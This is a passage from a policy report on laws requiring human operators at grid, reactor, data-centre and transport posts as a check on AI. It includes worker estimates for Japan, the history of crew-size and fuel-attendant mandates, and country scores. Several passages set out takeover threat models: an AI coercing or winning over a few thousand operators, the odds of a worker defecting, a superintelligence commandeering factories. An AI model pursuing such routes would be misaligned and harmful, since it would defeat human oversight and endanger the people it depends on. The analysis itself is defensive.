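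Lee thinks that even a society in which AI made all the decisions and people followed instructions through earpieces would need tens of millions of these workers, not thousands. One of his reasons is geography. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of the work that its machines can't do, that person has to be in Chile. The same goes for logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling under buildings to connect cables. He also argues that if a thousand people were enough, the AI could instead use unreliable robots and constantly repair them. He says he doesn't know whether the true figure is in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

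If 50 million people sustain AI systems today and machines take over 99% of their work, the rest would still require 500,000 people. Reducing that number to 5,000 would require machines to do 99.99% of the work. Lee notes that Waymo's self-driving software already handled about 99% of cases ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long the rest would take.

Losing some workers would affect an AI sooner than losing others. AI Impacts, a research group, says that AI processors last only about five to seven years. If an AI had processors of all ages with an average life of six years, it would lose about a sixth of them each year, and without chip makers it could not replace them. Without grid operators and repair crews, it might lose its electricity within days or weeks.

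In an emergency, an AI may also need fewer workers than are employed now. *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence could take over existing factories and use their robots to build better ones, or use DNA laboratories to develop its own biotechnology. It could also accept slow, wasteful ways of making chips that no company would pay for. This is a reason to doubt Lee's high numbers, though the argument assumes an AI much more capable than people and doesn't cover how it would keep the power on in the meantime.

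### Why nobody has a better figure

Cotra would like someone to map the whole production chain and track how many people could die without affecting the AI systems. No such map seems to exist. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses public data to trace links between organizations, from hardware manufacturers and data annotators to the users of AI products. Globaia has an interactive map of 109 production stages in 15 countries. It marks 32 stages as chokepoints because one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply, so a stage can be a chokepoint even if robots do all the work.

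Even a good map of the chokepoints might not show how many workers they require. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects a period when AI systems do most of the research, many robots are at work, and people still do scattered tasks. At that point, perhaps nobody will know which of those people are irreplaceable. A company could find out by running a plant without them, but a rule requiring human operators would forbid that.

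Counting a country's whole population would also be misleading. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models an AI population that suffers repeated shocks and relies on people to restore it. It assumes that people's capacity to do this never falls as their number grows. But if only 50 people in a country of 100 million know how to restart the grid, only those 50 count for this purpose.

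### How many people it takes to fill one post

A year has 8,760 hours. The number of employees needed to keep one post filled throughout it, or the shift factor, is therefore

shift factor = 8,760 / hours each employee actually works at the post in a year

Prisons publish some of the clearest figures, because they have to staff posts day and night. A full-time employee in Nevada's prisons has 2,086 contracted hours a year, according to the Nevada Department of Corrections (2014). If nobody took leave or fell ill, staffing one post around the clock would take 4.2 employees, a number known as the shift factor. The Virginia Department of Corrections (2024) reports a statewide average shift factor of 5.13, from a calculation made in 2006. This implies that each employee works about 1,708 hours a year, 378 hours (about 47 eight-hour days) fewer than the Nevada contract.

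A workbook for jails from the US National Institute of Corrections (NIC) also calculates the factor from net annual work hours. Nevada adds an allowance for vacancies. In its example, an average of 12 unfilled jobs removes 25,032 hours a year, enough to leave almost three round-the-clock posts empty. The allowance is useful for planning overtime, but the estimates below leave it out because it would make the mandate appear to require more workers when there is a staff shortage.

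Five people per post is a reasonable figure for control rooms and matches the five rotating shifts that American regulators expect at nuclear plants. Each post would need more people if operators also had to stay able to run equipment by hand. Two extra weeks of practice a year would raise Virginia's factor from 5.13 to 5.38, which means about 5% more people.

### An estimate for Japan

Japan is a useful test because its workforce is ageing and it publishes many of the relevant counts. The estimate uses the formula

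workers = (posts × 5) + people already counted by occupation

The factor of five applies only to posts. A count of train drivers already includes those who are at home asleep.

The inputs vary in quality. Japan has no readily comparable count of grid operators, so the estimate scales down the American figure. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 9,040 power distributors and dispatchers in figures current in mid-2024. Japan generates a little under a quarter as much electricity as the United States, which implies about 2,100 operators. Scaling by population instead gives about 3,300, because Japan has more than a third as many people.

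| Mandate | Group | Basis | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Grid control rooms | US count, scaled | 2,700 | 2,100–3,300 |
| Narrow | Reactor control rooms | 33 usable reactors, 20 operators each | 660 | 300–1,300 |
| Narrow | Data-centre control rooms | 200 sites, two posts each | 2,000 | 500–6,000 |
| Middle | Port cranes | Hours of crane work | 2,000 | 1,000–5,000 |
| Middle | Train drivers | Approximate national total | 40,000 | 30,000–50,000 |
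| Middle | Air traffic controllers | Approximate national total | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Middle | Substation crews | 7,000 substations, 0.8 workers each | 5,600 | 3,000–20,000 |
| Broad | Truck drivers | National total | 850,000 | 800,000–900,000 |
| Broad | Chip-factory workers | Approximate industry total | 150,000 | 100,000–200,000 |
| Broad | Mine and quarry workers | Approximate industry total | 20,000 | 10,000–30,000 |

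Each broader mandate includes the groups in the narrower ones. The narrow mandate would require about 5,400 workers, with a range of 2,900 to 10,600. The middle one would require about 55,000 (39,000 to 88,000), and the broad one about 1.1 million (0.95 million to 1.2 million).

The data-centre figure is based on guesses about which sites the law would cover and how many people it would require at each. The crane figure starts from the roughly 22 million TEU that Japanese ports handle each year. At 1.5 TEU per lift and 25 lifts an hour, quay cranes would work about 590,000 hours. Allowing twice as many hours for yard cranes brings the total to 1.8 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,000 people. The estimate doubles that number of people to cover waiting time. The substation ratio comes from the hypothetical utility in the previous section, which needed 80 travelling workers for 100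 stations.

Errors in these guesses hardly affect the comparison between the three mandates. Even if the narrow mandate needed twice as many workers as the top of its range, it would employ about one-fiftieth as many people as the broad one. Truck drivers make up almost four-fifths of the broad total, so whether to include them affects that total more than all the other choices combined.

The broad mandate still wouldn't cover everything AI systems need, because Japan imports most of its ore and fuel, and factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips. A much broader rule could cover, at most, all "social infrastructure" jobs, which include health care, retail, transport and construction. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare puts about 35% of the country's workers, more than 23 million people, in this category. A rule on this scale would come closer to preserving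 workers' political power, but it would go far beyond protecting a few posts.

### Comparing the mandates with Japan's shrinking workforce

Japan's labor force passed 70 million for the first time in June 2024, according to the same ministry's white paper. Its working-age population will shrink by about 800,000 a year in the 2030s and 2040s. The next table compares the mandates with both figures, assuming that employers replace 5% of the required workers each year and that each worker costs ¥7 million a year. The fourth column uses the roughly 710,000 people who will turn 20 each year in the mid-2040s.

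| Mandate | Share of labor force | Share of one year's decline | Share of 20-year-olds needed as recruits | Annual wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (5,400) | 1 in 13,000 | 0.7% | 1 in 2,600 | ¥38 billion |
| Middle (55,000) | 1 in 1,300 | 7% | 1 in 260 | ¥385 billion |
| Middle with all electrical safety workers (240,000) | 1 in 290 | 30% | 1 in 59 | ¥1.7 trillion |
| Broad (1.1 million) | 1 in 65 | 134% | 1 in 13 | ¥7.5 trillion |

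The recruitment column is the best test, because employers would have to attract new people every year to meet a mandate. Demographic decline hardly threatens the narrow mandate, for which Japan would need about 270 recruits a year. Doubling operators' pay would cost another ¥38 billion. Citizenship rules, clearance or slow training could still create a shortage, but probably one small enough to fix by training more people.

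The broad mandate would be very hard to staff, because one in every 13 young people would have to take one of its jobs, mostly driving trucks. Replacing only the truck drivers who are now 50 or older would take nearly 27,000 people a year for fifteen years. Japan could recruit some of them abroad, but hospitals and builders would be looking for workers at the same time. The wage bill of ¥7.5 trillion, a little over 1% of GDP, doesn't include the gains Japan would forgo from trucks that could drive day and night.

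The middle mandate would cost about as much as the economy ministry's AI budget for fiscal 2026, which looks affordable nationally. But nearly three-quarters of the workers it would require are train drivers, and Fukui Railway has already cut services because it was short of drivers. A national surplus of drivers wouldn't help a small railway that paid less than its neighbours.

The estimate for the middle mandate is also low because it includes the crews that maintain substations but not those who rebuild power lines after a storm. Adding all of Japan's electrical safety workers, whom METI expects to be scarce by 2040, raises the total to about 240,000.

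Related trades have similar problems. MLIT expects the number of skilled construction workers to fall by 7 to 8% every five years, and about half were already 50 or older in 2025. The labor ministry reports that its group of security, transport and construction jobs has an especially high share of workers over 65. These categories are broad. Still, line crews need people who can climb and lift, so later retirement will help them less than it helps control rooms.

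So demography doesn't threaten only the broad mandate. It also threatens a mandate of moderate size if that mandate relies on physical work outdoors.

### Why a cheap mandate may protect less

The narrow mandate is feasible because it requires so few workers, but their small number is also the main objection to it. Japan's 5,400 operators would fall within the range that worries Cotra. If machines could do everything else, an AI would need to bypass, coerce or persuade only a few thousand people.

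In practice, an AI might need far fewer operators. The 5,400 operators fill about 1,080 posts, at five people each. Someone who ignored labor law could make people work 12 hours every day, so each post would need only two people and the total would fall to about 2,200. An AI also wouldn't need the whole country. One regional control room with five posts and ten data centres with two posts each would have 25 posts, which 50 coerced people could fill.

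A supporter of the narrow mandate could reply that bargaining power doesn't depend on headcount. In the model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), the gains an AI gets from trading with people fall to zero as its dependence on them ends. Legal arrangements can protect people only while

AI's dependence on people + AI's cost of conflict > the share people need

This condition doesn't depend on the number of workers. If 5,000 operators can shut everything down and an AI can't replace them, they have as much leverage as a million people would. According to the paper, once this leverage is gone, only another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself could enforce a law that binds AI. A mandate therefore has to prevent AI from replacing the operators in the first place.

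Adding workers doesn't always make a human chokepoint more secure. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of winning over any given worker, and needs only one to connect a breaker to the network. The chance that at least one worker defects is about 10% with 10 workers and 63% with 100. If the AI instead needs all 10 members of a crew, and each decides independently, its chance is almost zero. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because the same threat or false instrument reading could sway the whole crew at once.

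A small workforce is also easier to vet, pay well and train to recognise deception. A state could divide essential controls between people in different places so that no single defector could surrender them, although that would require more posts. With a million truck drivers, the state could do little more than check licences. Each driver also provides less protection than a worker at an essential control, because a self-driving truck can operate without a driver.

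Line crews seem to offer the best protection per worker. The grid can't go long without them, and they are hard to hold under guard in one place because storms and faults occur all over the country. They would protect people only as long as robots couldn't do the repairs, or the law kept such robots from being built in large numbers. But a mandate that included line crews would cost over forty times as much in wages as the narrow one, and would depend on workers Japan already struggles to recruit.

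## When a costly mandate is still credible

Japan could keep 5,400 operators in its control rooms, but governments sometimes drop rules they could sustain. The fifth premise is that costly mandates do not last, or that nobody believes they will. The history of such rules is mixed. American states kept requiring firemen on locomotives that had no fire to tend, while Oregon let drivers pump their own fuel after station owners ran short of attendants.

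### Why a government may abandon its own rule

A rule can be the best one to announce and still not be worth keeping once people have acted on their expectations of it. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with a flood plain where a government would prefer nobody to build. If people believed that the government would never pay for dams, they would live elsewhere. But they know that the government will want to protect their houses once they are standing, so they build there and the government pays for the dams.

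In the two-period version, S is the benefit to society, x₁ and x₂ are people's decisions in each period, and π₂ is the policy in the second period. A government that waits until the second period treats x₁ as settled and chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

or, in words, so that no small change in policy would do any more good. A government that could bind itself in advance would also count the effect of the expected policy on people's earlier decisions:

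∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

Kydland and Prescott stress that even if the later government weighs every future consequence correctly, it has no reason to consider how expectations of its choice influenced people in the past.

Suppose that in 2026 a state requires human operators in its power stations and values the protection this gives against AI at $100 million a year. Owners are about to buy equipment that will last for decades. In 2036 the state reviews the rule.

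| | Owners expected the rule to stay | Owners expected it to go |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment they bought | Needs operators | Runs by itself |
| Trained operators in 2036 | Enough | Very few |
| Annual cost of keeping the rule | $60 million | $150 million |
| Annual value of the protection | $100 million | $100 million |
| The state's best choice in 2036 | Keep the rule | Repeal it |

The $150 million includes the cost of refitting the stations so that they depend on people again. Owners who want to automate can therefore buy the automatic equipment and wait for the state to give in. The state ends up with no protection, although a rule that owners expected it to enforce would have been worth $40 million a year more than it cost.

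A labor shortage makes this worse. If the shortage adds $20 million a year to wages, the rule costs $80 million, and the state still keeps it if owners trusted it. If the shortage adds $50 million, the rule costs $110 million, and the state repeals it even though owners complied in good faith. Owners who foresee this from population forecasts will buy the automatic equipment in 2026, ten years before the shortage arrives.

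The $100 million is the uncertain number. Protection against AI becomes more valuable as AI becomes more capable, but the rule also becomes more expensive. A government that doubts AI is dangerous will count the cost of the rule but value the protection at close to zero.

A law against building houses on the flood plain would solve the problem there. The equivalent for power stations would be a law against installing equipment that can run without people. A rule that only requires someone to sit in the control room still lets owners install that equipment in preparation for the rule's repeal.

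### How a mandate weakens

Governments often relax a mandate several times before they repeal it. Oregon's rule on fuel attendants went through most of the usual steps.

| Step | Oregon's fuel stations | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Posts go unfilled | Owners close pumps or shut at night | German signal boxes close |
| The state grants waivers | The fire marshal suspends the rule in emergencies | American railroads may apply to run one-person trains |
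| Qualifications fall | None: the job needs little training | Japan and Britain accept train drivers at 18 |
| Each worker covers more | Drivers may serve themselves at up to half the pumps | Japan's chief electrical engineers supervise more sites |
| The state repeals the rule | 20 rural counties allow stations with no attendant | Germany allows trucks without drivers in approved areas |

The steps need not come in this order. Oregon exempted rural stations at night before it issued any statewide waiver.

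Even short waivers can damage a mandate, because they work as trials. According to Oregon Catalyst's *Rep. Boshart Davis*, a statement by one of the 2023 law's sponsors, the fire marshal temporarily lifted the self-service ban across the state in 2020, 2021 and 2022. Drivers who had already filled their own tanks for weeks had less reason to fear a permanent change. If a grid ran without operators for a month during an epidemic, many people would conclude that it didn't need them. The month would be reasonable evidence about the risk of blackouts, but little evidence about whether AI systems should depend on people.

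### Firemen on diesel locomotives

A fireman on a steam locomotive tended the fire that heated the boiler. Diesel locomotives don't need a fireman, but in 1937 American railroads agreed with the unions to keep firemen on them. Many states also had full-crew laws, which set a minimum crew size. Arkansas's 1907 law required six people on a freight train of more than 25 cars: an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen.

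By the early 1960s, diesel locomotives hauled nearly all American rail freight. Congress sent the dispute to arbitrators, who in 1963 allowed railroads to eliminate up to 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. States with full-crew laws could still require firemen, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Engineers v. Chicago, R.I. & Pac. R. Co.* (1966) that Congress had not meant to override state laws.

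The railroads then argued that the Arkansas laws no longer made trains safer. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the laws, as it had in 1911, 1916 and 1931. Unions said that firemen kept a lookout, inspected the engine and could relieve an engineer who fell ill. The evidence was mixed. Accidents had increased between 1964 and 1966 as crews shrank, though this doesn't prove that smaller crews caused the increase. The Court left the decision to legislators. Arkansas voters had rejected repeal by a wide margin in 1958.

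Other states relaxed their crew rules sooner. A New York commission reported that the rules no longer had any reasonable connection with safety (New York Supreme Court, 1965). In 1966 the legislature repealed two of the state's three crew laws but kept the one that required a fireman. California put the arbitrators' award into effect through its Labor Code's *Railroad Anti-Featherbedding Law of 1964*. Featherbedding means employing people who have no useful work.

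The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that opposes crew rules, complains in *Department of Transportation Should Rescind Crew-Size ‘Featherbedding’ Proposal* that firemen stayed on diesels through the 1980s, which would be about half a century after the 1937 agreement. At least 13 states still had some kind of crew-size law in 2020, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2020).

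The laws requiring firemen are good evidence that a mandate can outlast its technical purpose, but weak evidence that one could survive a labor shortage. Railroads in those decades were cutting jobs, so they could easily find firemen, and many workers had a job to defend. The laws also created no human chokepoint, because a diesel locomotive would have run just as well without the fireman.

### Fuel attendants in Oregon and New Jersey

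New Jersey banned self-service fuel in 1949 and Oregon in 1951, both citing safety. Both states faced similar complaints about staffing after the pandemic, so comparing them is a rough test of how a labor shortage affects such a mandate.

Difficulty finding staff drove Oregon's early exemptions. From 2016, counties with up to 40,000 people could allow self-service between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., according to Convenience Store News, and the state later extended this to all hours in sparsely populated areas. In *Self-serve gas will be legal in Oregon when governor signs bill* (Foden-Vencil, 2023), Marie Dodds of the motoring organisation AAA said small-town stations couldn't always find people to work around the clock, and drivers had been getting stranded.

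Selsky (2023) reports in *'It's about time'* that the shortage also helped revive the campaign for a statewide law. One station owner told legislators that he paid top wages with insurance and retirement benefits and still couldn't fill his posts. Others said in East Oregonian's *How will self-serve gas stations impact Oregonians?* that pay was not the problem, because they matched what other retailers paid. But matching retail pay doesn't rule out pay as the problem, because attendants also had to stand outside in heat and wildfire smoke.

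A union for fuel workers at grocery stores expected the law to cause layoffs. The Northwest Grocery Association replied that most stations had already closed half their pumps for lack of staff, according to Boing Boing (2023). Both could be right, since rural stations had more trouble hiring than city ones. The law passed 47 to 10 in the House and 16 to 9 in the Senate. It still requires stations in the more populous counties to provide attendants for at least half their pumps and to charge the same price at attended and self-service pumps.

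New Jersey's station owners made the same complaint. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Want to pump your own gas in New Jersey?* (2022), one says he has to close midday because he can't find attendants. Their trade association, which had defended the ban on self-service for three decades, had already changed sides, citing closed pumps (*Sweeney clashes with lobbyists on self-service gas pumps in NJ*, from WHYY). But the state Senate president refused to hold a vote. Lakewood Alerts' *New Jersey Assembly Leader Slams Door on Self-Serve Gas Push* reports that the Assembly speaker has since ruled out a vote while he is speaker. The ban remains, though legislators introduced another bill in January 2026.

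Most New Jersey voters agree with their leaders on banning self-service fuel. In the FDU Poll's *NJ Voters Still Prefer Full Service at the Pumps* (2026), 64% backed the ban and 24% opposed it, nearly the same as in 2012. An Oregon poll found 63% in favour of self-service. Question wording probably explains some of this gap. When the Monmouth University Poll (2022) asked about allowing self-service while keeping attendants as an option, 63% of New Jersey men and 45% of women agreed.

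A labor shortage therefore explains why Oregon began in the countryside and probably why it acted statewide in 2023. It can't explain why the two states differed, because New Jersey had a shortage too. New Jersey has no region as sparsely populated as eastern Oregon, and two of its legislative leaders could block a bill. The cost to each driver was also small. The station owners estimated that self-service would save at least 15 cents a gallon, which is at least $75 a year for someone who buys 500 gallons.

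### Whether a shortage weakens resistance

How hard people fight for a mandate depends partly on how many workers would lose their jobs without it. Automating a vacant post puts nobody out of work. The Philadelphia Inquirer observed that New Jersey's tight labor market had muted the usual objection about jobs. On this view, demographic decline reduces support for a mandate as well as the supply of workers needed to meet it.

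Scarcity can also give workers bargaining power, which Southern's train drivers in Britain used when they refused overtime. They had this power because they were unionised and would have taken a long time to replace. Fuel attendants are quick to replace, and few if any belong to a union, according to the New Jersey State AFL-CIO, a union federation that defends the ban. A shortage is therefore more likely to weaken mandates that cover easily learned jobs and to strengthen those that cover licensed, unionised workers, at least until a machine can replace them.

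Control-room operators are more like the drivers, but the law may limit their power. Since 1953, Japan has banned strikes that interrupt the electricity supply. In 1981, President Reagan fired more than 11,000 US air traffic controllers who had struck illegally. Workers can also use their power to win better pay rather than to keep the mandate, as the West Coast dockworkers did.

Surveys give little evidence that ageing societies welcome robots. In the EU's Eurobarometer, the share of people with a positive view of robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 61% in 2017, though the later question also mentioned AI. In 2017, 72% thought that robots and AI take people's jobs, and older respondents were less favourable than younger ones. In New Jersey, 61% of voters aged 65 and over supported the attendants' mandate, compared with 68% of those aged 30 and under, but the poll included too few young voters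 for this difference to be reliable. These surveys didn't include a question about whether the law should reserve certain posts for people, so they are only indirect evidence about mandates.

Customers meet New Jersey's gas station attendants and like the service, an advantage that grid operators lack. Most voters have never seen a grid control room and would not notice if it were unstaffed.

### What makes a commitment hold

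Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a government departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change. They suggest that new rules might take effect only after two years. Two years would be too short for a human-operation mandate, because equipment lasts for decades. If a repeal took ten years to take effect, an owner buying a crane or a turbine could not count on an early financial return from removing the operator.

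They also allow faster changes in emergencies. That exception would be dangerous here because an owner with unfilled posts will describe the shortage as an emergency. The law would need to exclude foreseeable shortages from the exception and make every waiver expire within weeks.

An independent regulator can resist pressure from owners and ministers, but its legal purpose matters as much as its independence. An agency charged with preventing accidents has good reason to approve a machine that causes fewer accidents than people do. A regulator enforcing a mandate to limit AI would therefore need a law that makes dependence on people an aim in itself.

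Courts protect a mandate against challenges from companies better than against repeal by politicians. The Supreme Court upheld the Arkansas laws because it thought elected legislators should decide how much safety was worth, and by the same reasoning those legislators could repeal them. Judges can make an agency justify a change of policy, but only a constitutional rule would bind the legislature. Few countries would put crew sizes in a constitution.

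Foreign recognition, which supports the two-pilot rule, is stronger because a government can't remove it on its own. States could do something similar for power grids by agreeing to deny chips or electricity trade to any country that lets its grid run without human operators, though they would first have to detect the breach.

Making owners liable for damage would work for ordinary accidents, because an insurer would charge more for a station that ran without its required operator, or refuse to cover it. But no insurer could pay for an AI takeover, and there might be nobody left to make a claim. The owner would have to be penalized for running without an operator, whether or not any harm followed, and the penalty would have to exceed what the owner saved. The longshore contract's fine may not be that large. Someone also has to enforce the penalty. Foden-Vencil notes that in Oregon only fire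 marshals, not police, could issue tickets for self-service, and the state had fewer than three dozen marshals for more than 2,000 stations.

Funded training addresses the demographic pressure most directly, because it lowers the cost of keeping the rule. The state could pay for training places and regular practice at running equipment by hand, so that owners could not claim a lack of candidates. Japan's narrow mandate would need about 270 recruits a year. If each cost ¥20 million to train, the bill would be ¥5.4 billion a year, or about a seventh of the operators' wages. The state would have to keep paying even when every post was full, which is when a finance ministry is most likely to cut the programme.

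## Which countries would find mandates most costly and least credible

South Korea and China would probably have the most trouble with human-operation mandates, followed by Japan. Mandates would cost the United States much less, but it has other reasons to drop them. No published index seems to measure the cost or credibility of such rules, so the ranking below is this report's own.

Each of ten countries gets a cost score (0 to 7) and a credibility score (0 to 8). The cost score estimates how much economic pressure a mandate would face, and the credibility score estimates how well the country's institutions would hold up under that pressure. The scores are separate because a country may be able to afford a mandate and still abandon it.

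### The cost score

The largest share of the cost score, up to three points, depends on how far the UN expects the working-age population to fall between 2023 and 2050. The figures for France, the United Kingdom, Australia and India are approximate. The OECD's *Demographic old-age to working-age ratio*, which defines working age as 20 to 64 and runs to 2064, also projects growth in Australia (more than 20%) and India (14%).

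A country can score up to two points based on migrants' share of its population in 2024, rounded from UN estimates. Countries with few migrants score higher because they have less experience filling jobs from abroad. This measures past openness to migrants rather than current law. Countries whose working-age population is not shrinking get no points on this measure.

The last two points reflect readiness to automate, because a country that could easily automate gives up more by requiring human operators. The readiness scores come from the Economist Intelligence Unit's *The Automation Readiness Index* (2018), which rated 25 countries on policies for innovation, education and the labor market. The index is eight years old, and ABB, a robot maker, commissioned it.

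| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in working-age population | None | Under 20% | 20–30% | Over 30% |
| Migrants' share, if that population is shrinking | 10% or more | 2–10% | Under 2% | – |
| Automation readiness | Below 65 | 65–80 | Above 80 | – |

The next table gives each figure with its points in brackets.

| | Working-age population to 2050 | Migrants' share | Automation readiness | Cost (of 7) |
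|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | −35% (3) | 4% (1) | 91.3 (2) | 6 |
| Japan | −26% (2) | 3% (1) | 82.6 (2) | 5 |
| China | −24% (2) | 0.1% (2) | 67.1 (1) | 5 |
| Germany | −17% (1) | 20% (0) | 89.6 (2) | 3 |
| Italy | −28% (2) | 11% (0) | 67.5 (1) | 3 |
| France | −5% (1) | 14% (0) | 78.9 (1) | 2 |
| United Kingdom | +3% (0) | 17% (0) | 73.1 (1) | 1 |
| United States | +4% (0) | 15% (0) | 72.0 (1) | 1 |
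| Australia | +15% (0) | 30% (0) | 70.4 (1) | 1 |
| India | +15% (0) | 0.3% (0) | 47.2 (0) | 0 |

Vacancy rates in transport and utilities would be a useful fourth indicator, but no comparable data seem to cover all ten countries. Eurostat's *Euro area job vacancy rate at 2.4%* puts the euro area rate for transport and storage at 2.2% in early 2025, slightly below the rate for the whole economy. Trading Economics' *Job Vacancy Rate* shows 2.2% for Germany in September 2025, but that figure combines transport with shops, hotels and restaurants.

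Job vacancy rates for whole economies are a poor substitute. Euronews' *Over 1 million jobs are vacant in Germany* (2025) puts the rate at 2.5% in Germany and France and 1.7% in Italy, although Italy's workforce will shrink the fastest of the three. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus job vacancy rate holds steady in early 2026* (2026) reports that the rate fell by 0.4 percentage points in Italy and 0.3 in France over the following year. Eurostat warns that the French and Italian data are not strictly comparable with other countries' because they leave out public administration and parts of education and health care.

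The cost score therefore leaves vacancies out, and the sensitivity test below treats them as an unknown worth up to two points.

### The credibility score

Collective agreements cover very different shares of workers in the ten countries. They covered 98 to 100% of workers in France and Italy in 2018 and under 20% in Japan and the United States, according to the OECD's *Collective bargaining*. The table uses 2024 figures for France and Germany from Eurofound's *Collective bargaining coverage rates in Member States with a national minimum wage*, and OECD statistics from 2018 to 2020 for the other developed countries. China and India have no comparable figures. The table gives both zero because China allows no independent unions and most Indian workers have informal jobs.

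For courts and regulators, the score uses the overall rating in the World Justice Project's *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025*, which draws on surveys of the public and of legal experts in 143 countries. The rating covers regulatory enforcement and judicial limits on government, but also corruption, crime and civil liberties, so it's broader than the question requires.

The score for a country's record on existing mandates is a judgement based on cases from about the last ten years. A country gets two points if it adopted a national mandate over its industry's objections and kept it, one if its record is mixed or thin, and zero if it has removed posts on a large scale and has no known case of keeping a post that employers wanted to abolish.

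The last indicator, manufacturing's share of GDP, is a proxy for dependence on exported goods. The figures are rounded World Bank data for about 2023. A rule that raises the price of electricity or slows the ports hurts exporters who compete with firms in countries without the rule, and those exporters will lobby against it.

| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective agreement coverage | Under 40% | 40–80% | Over 80% |
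| Rule of law | Below 0.60 | 0.60–0.75 | Above 0.75 |
| Record on mandates | Posts removed, none kept | Mixed or thin | New mandate adopted and kept |
| Manufacturing's share of GDP | Over 17% | 11–17% | Under 11% |

| | Coverage | Rule of law | Record | Manufacturing | Credibility (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | – (0) | 0.48 (0) | 0 | 26% (0) | 0 |
| South Korea | 15% (0) | 0.74 (1) | 1 | 25% (0) | 2 |
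| India | – (0) | 0.49 (0) | 1 | 13% (1) | 2 |
| Japan | 17% (0) | 0.78 (2) | 1 | 20% (0) | 3 |
| Germany | 49% (1) | 0.83 (2) | 1 | 18% (0) | 4 |
| Italy | 100% (2) | 0.66 (1) | 1 | 15% (1) | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 27% (0) | 0.78 (2) | 1 | 8% (2) | 5 |
| United States | 12% (0) | 0.68 (1) | 2 | 10% (2) | 5 |
| France | 98% (2) | 0.72 (1) | 1 | 10% (2) | 6 |
| Australia | 61% (1) | 0.80 (2) | 1 | 5% (2) | 6 |

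Japan, for example, has a cost score of 5. It gets two points because its working-age population will fall by 26%, one because migrants make up about 3% of its population, and two for its automation readiness of 82.6.

Japan scores 3 on credibility. It gets two points for its rule-of-law rating and one for its record of relaxing many mandates but usually still requiring a person somewhere. It gets none for union coverage, which is 17%, or for manufacturing, which makes up about a fifth of its economy.

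Requiring human operators would cost more in South Korea than in Japan, and the mandate would be less credible. In China, a mandate would cost as much as in Japan but be less credible. It is unclear whether South Korea or China ranks worse overall, because a mandate would cost more in South Korea but be less credible in China.

### Japan and South Korea

Although Japan scores low on credibility, it would probably enforce a mandate for as long as it was law and announce any relaxation in advance. The economy ministry published its reasons for letting each chief electrical engineer cover more sites, and the Digital Agency counts every rule on human presence that ministries have changed. Another country that had signed an agreement with Japan could see the mandate weakening and object. But power station owners can read the same documents and have good reason to expect further relaxation.

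South Korea faces the steepest decline of the ten, but even it could staff a small mandate. About 238,000 children were born there in 2024. If South Korea needed 270 recruits a year, the same number as Japan's narrow mandate, it would have to attract one in 880 of those children when they turned 20, compared with one in 2,600 in Japan. South Korea's cost score reflects pressure across the whole economy, which might affect a few thousand well-paid posts much less.

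Some Korean unions are strong despite the country's low bargaining coverage. They mostly bargain with single large employers, so they can be powerful in a car factory or on the railway and absent from small firms. According to the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*, union membership has fallen in most member countries since 1985 but stayed fairly stable in South Korea. In January 2026 Hyundai Motor's union objected to the company's plan for humanoid robots and said none could enter the factories without an agreement. A Korean mandate might therefore last longer on the railways than in trucking, where many drivers are self-employed.

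South Korean courts have also shown they can restrain a government. The Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol from office in April 2025 for declaring martial law. The country misses the top band for rule of law by 0.01, and one more point would put it level with Japan.

### China

China gets no points for credibility because no union, court or independent regulator could stop the leadership from dropping a mandate. The leadership might still keep one, since the state owns the grid companies and can order them to bear a cost that private owners would resist. If the Communist Party decided that people must keep physical control of power stations, it could probably impose the rule faster than any other government in the table.

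The Party also has some reason to keep people in work for now. Roughly one in six young people in China's urban labor force was unemployed in 2025, and most of the decline in the working-age population comes after 2030. A Chinese mandate adopted today would start while labor is fairly plentiful and become expensive later.

Outsiders would find it hard to trust a Chinese rule requiring human operators, because they would have to rely on official statements about staffing at thousands of sites, with no independent press or union to report a breach. Foreign governments would have more reason to believe in the rule if inspectors could visit the control rooms.

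### Germany, Italy and France

Germany and Italy have the same cost score because Germany is readier to automate, but Italy is losing workers faster. Pogliotti's *OECD Report* cites an OECD projection that Italy's population aged 20 to 64 will fall by 34%, or 12 million people, by 2060. The International's *Austria's Workforce to Shrink by 24% by 2060* gives a 23% fall for Germany on the same basis.

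Both countries could offset part of the loss. Germany received about 1.27 million immigrants in 2023, according to Euronews, more than any other EU country. Italy has one of the EU's lowest employment rates for women, so it has more unused labor than its age structure suggests. Its government came to power promising to restrict immigration, but in 2025 it approved nearly 500,000 work permits over three years for people from outside the EU.

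German labor institutions would slow the removal of operators more than they would prevent it. Employers must consult employee-elected works councils about new technology, and the councils can negotiate compensation if it leads to large job losses. As with the American dockworkers, this protects current workers better than it protects their positions. The share of German workers covered by collective agreements also fell from 54% in 2018 to 49% in 2024.

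Bargaining coverage probably overstates union strength in Italy and France. The OECD warns that high coverage can hide fragmented bargaining, weak unions or agreements that have expired but still apply. Only about a tenth of French workers belong to a union, and France's score would fall from 6 to 4 if it were based on membership instead. Paris has also automated two of its old metro lines, after agreeing to give the drivers other work.

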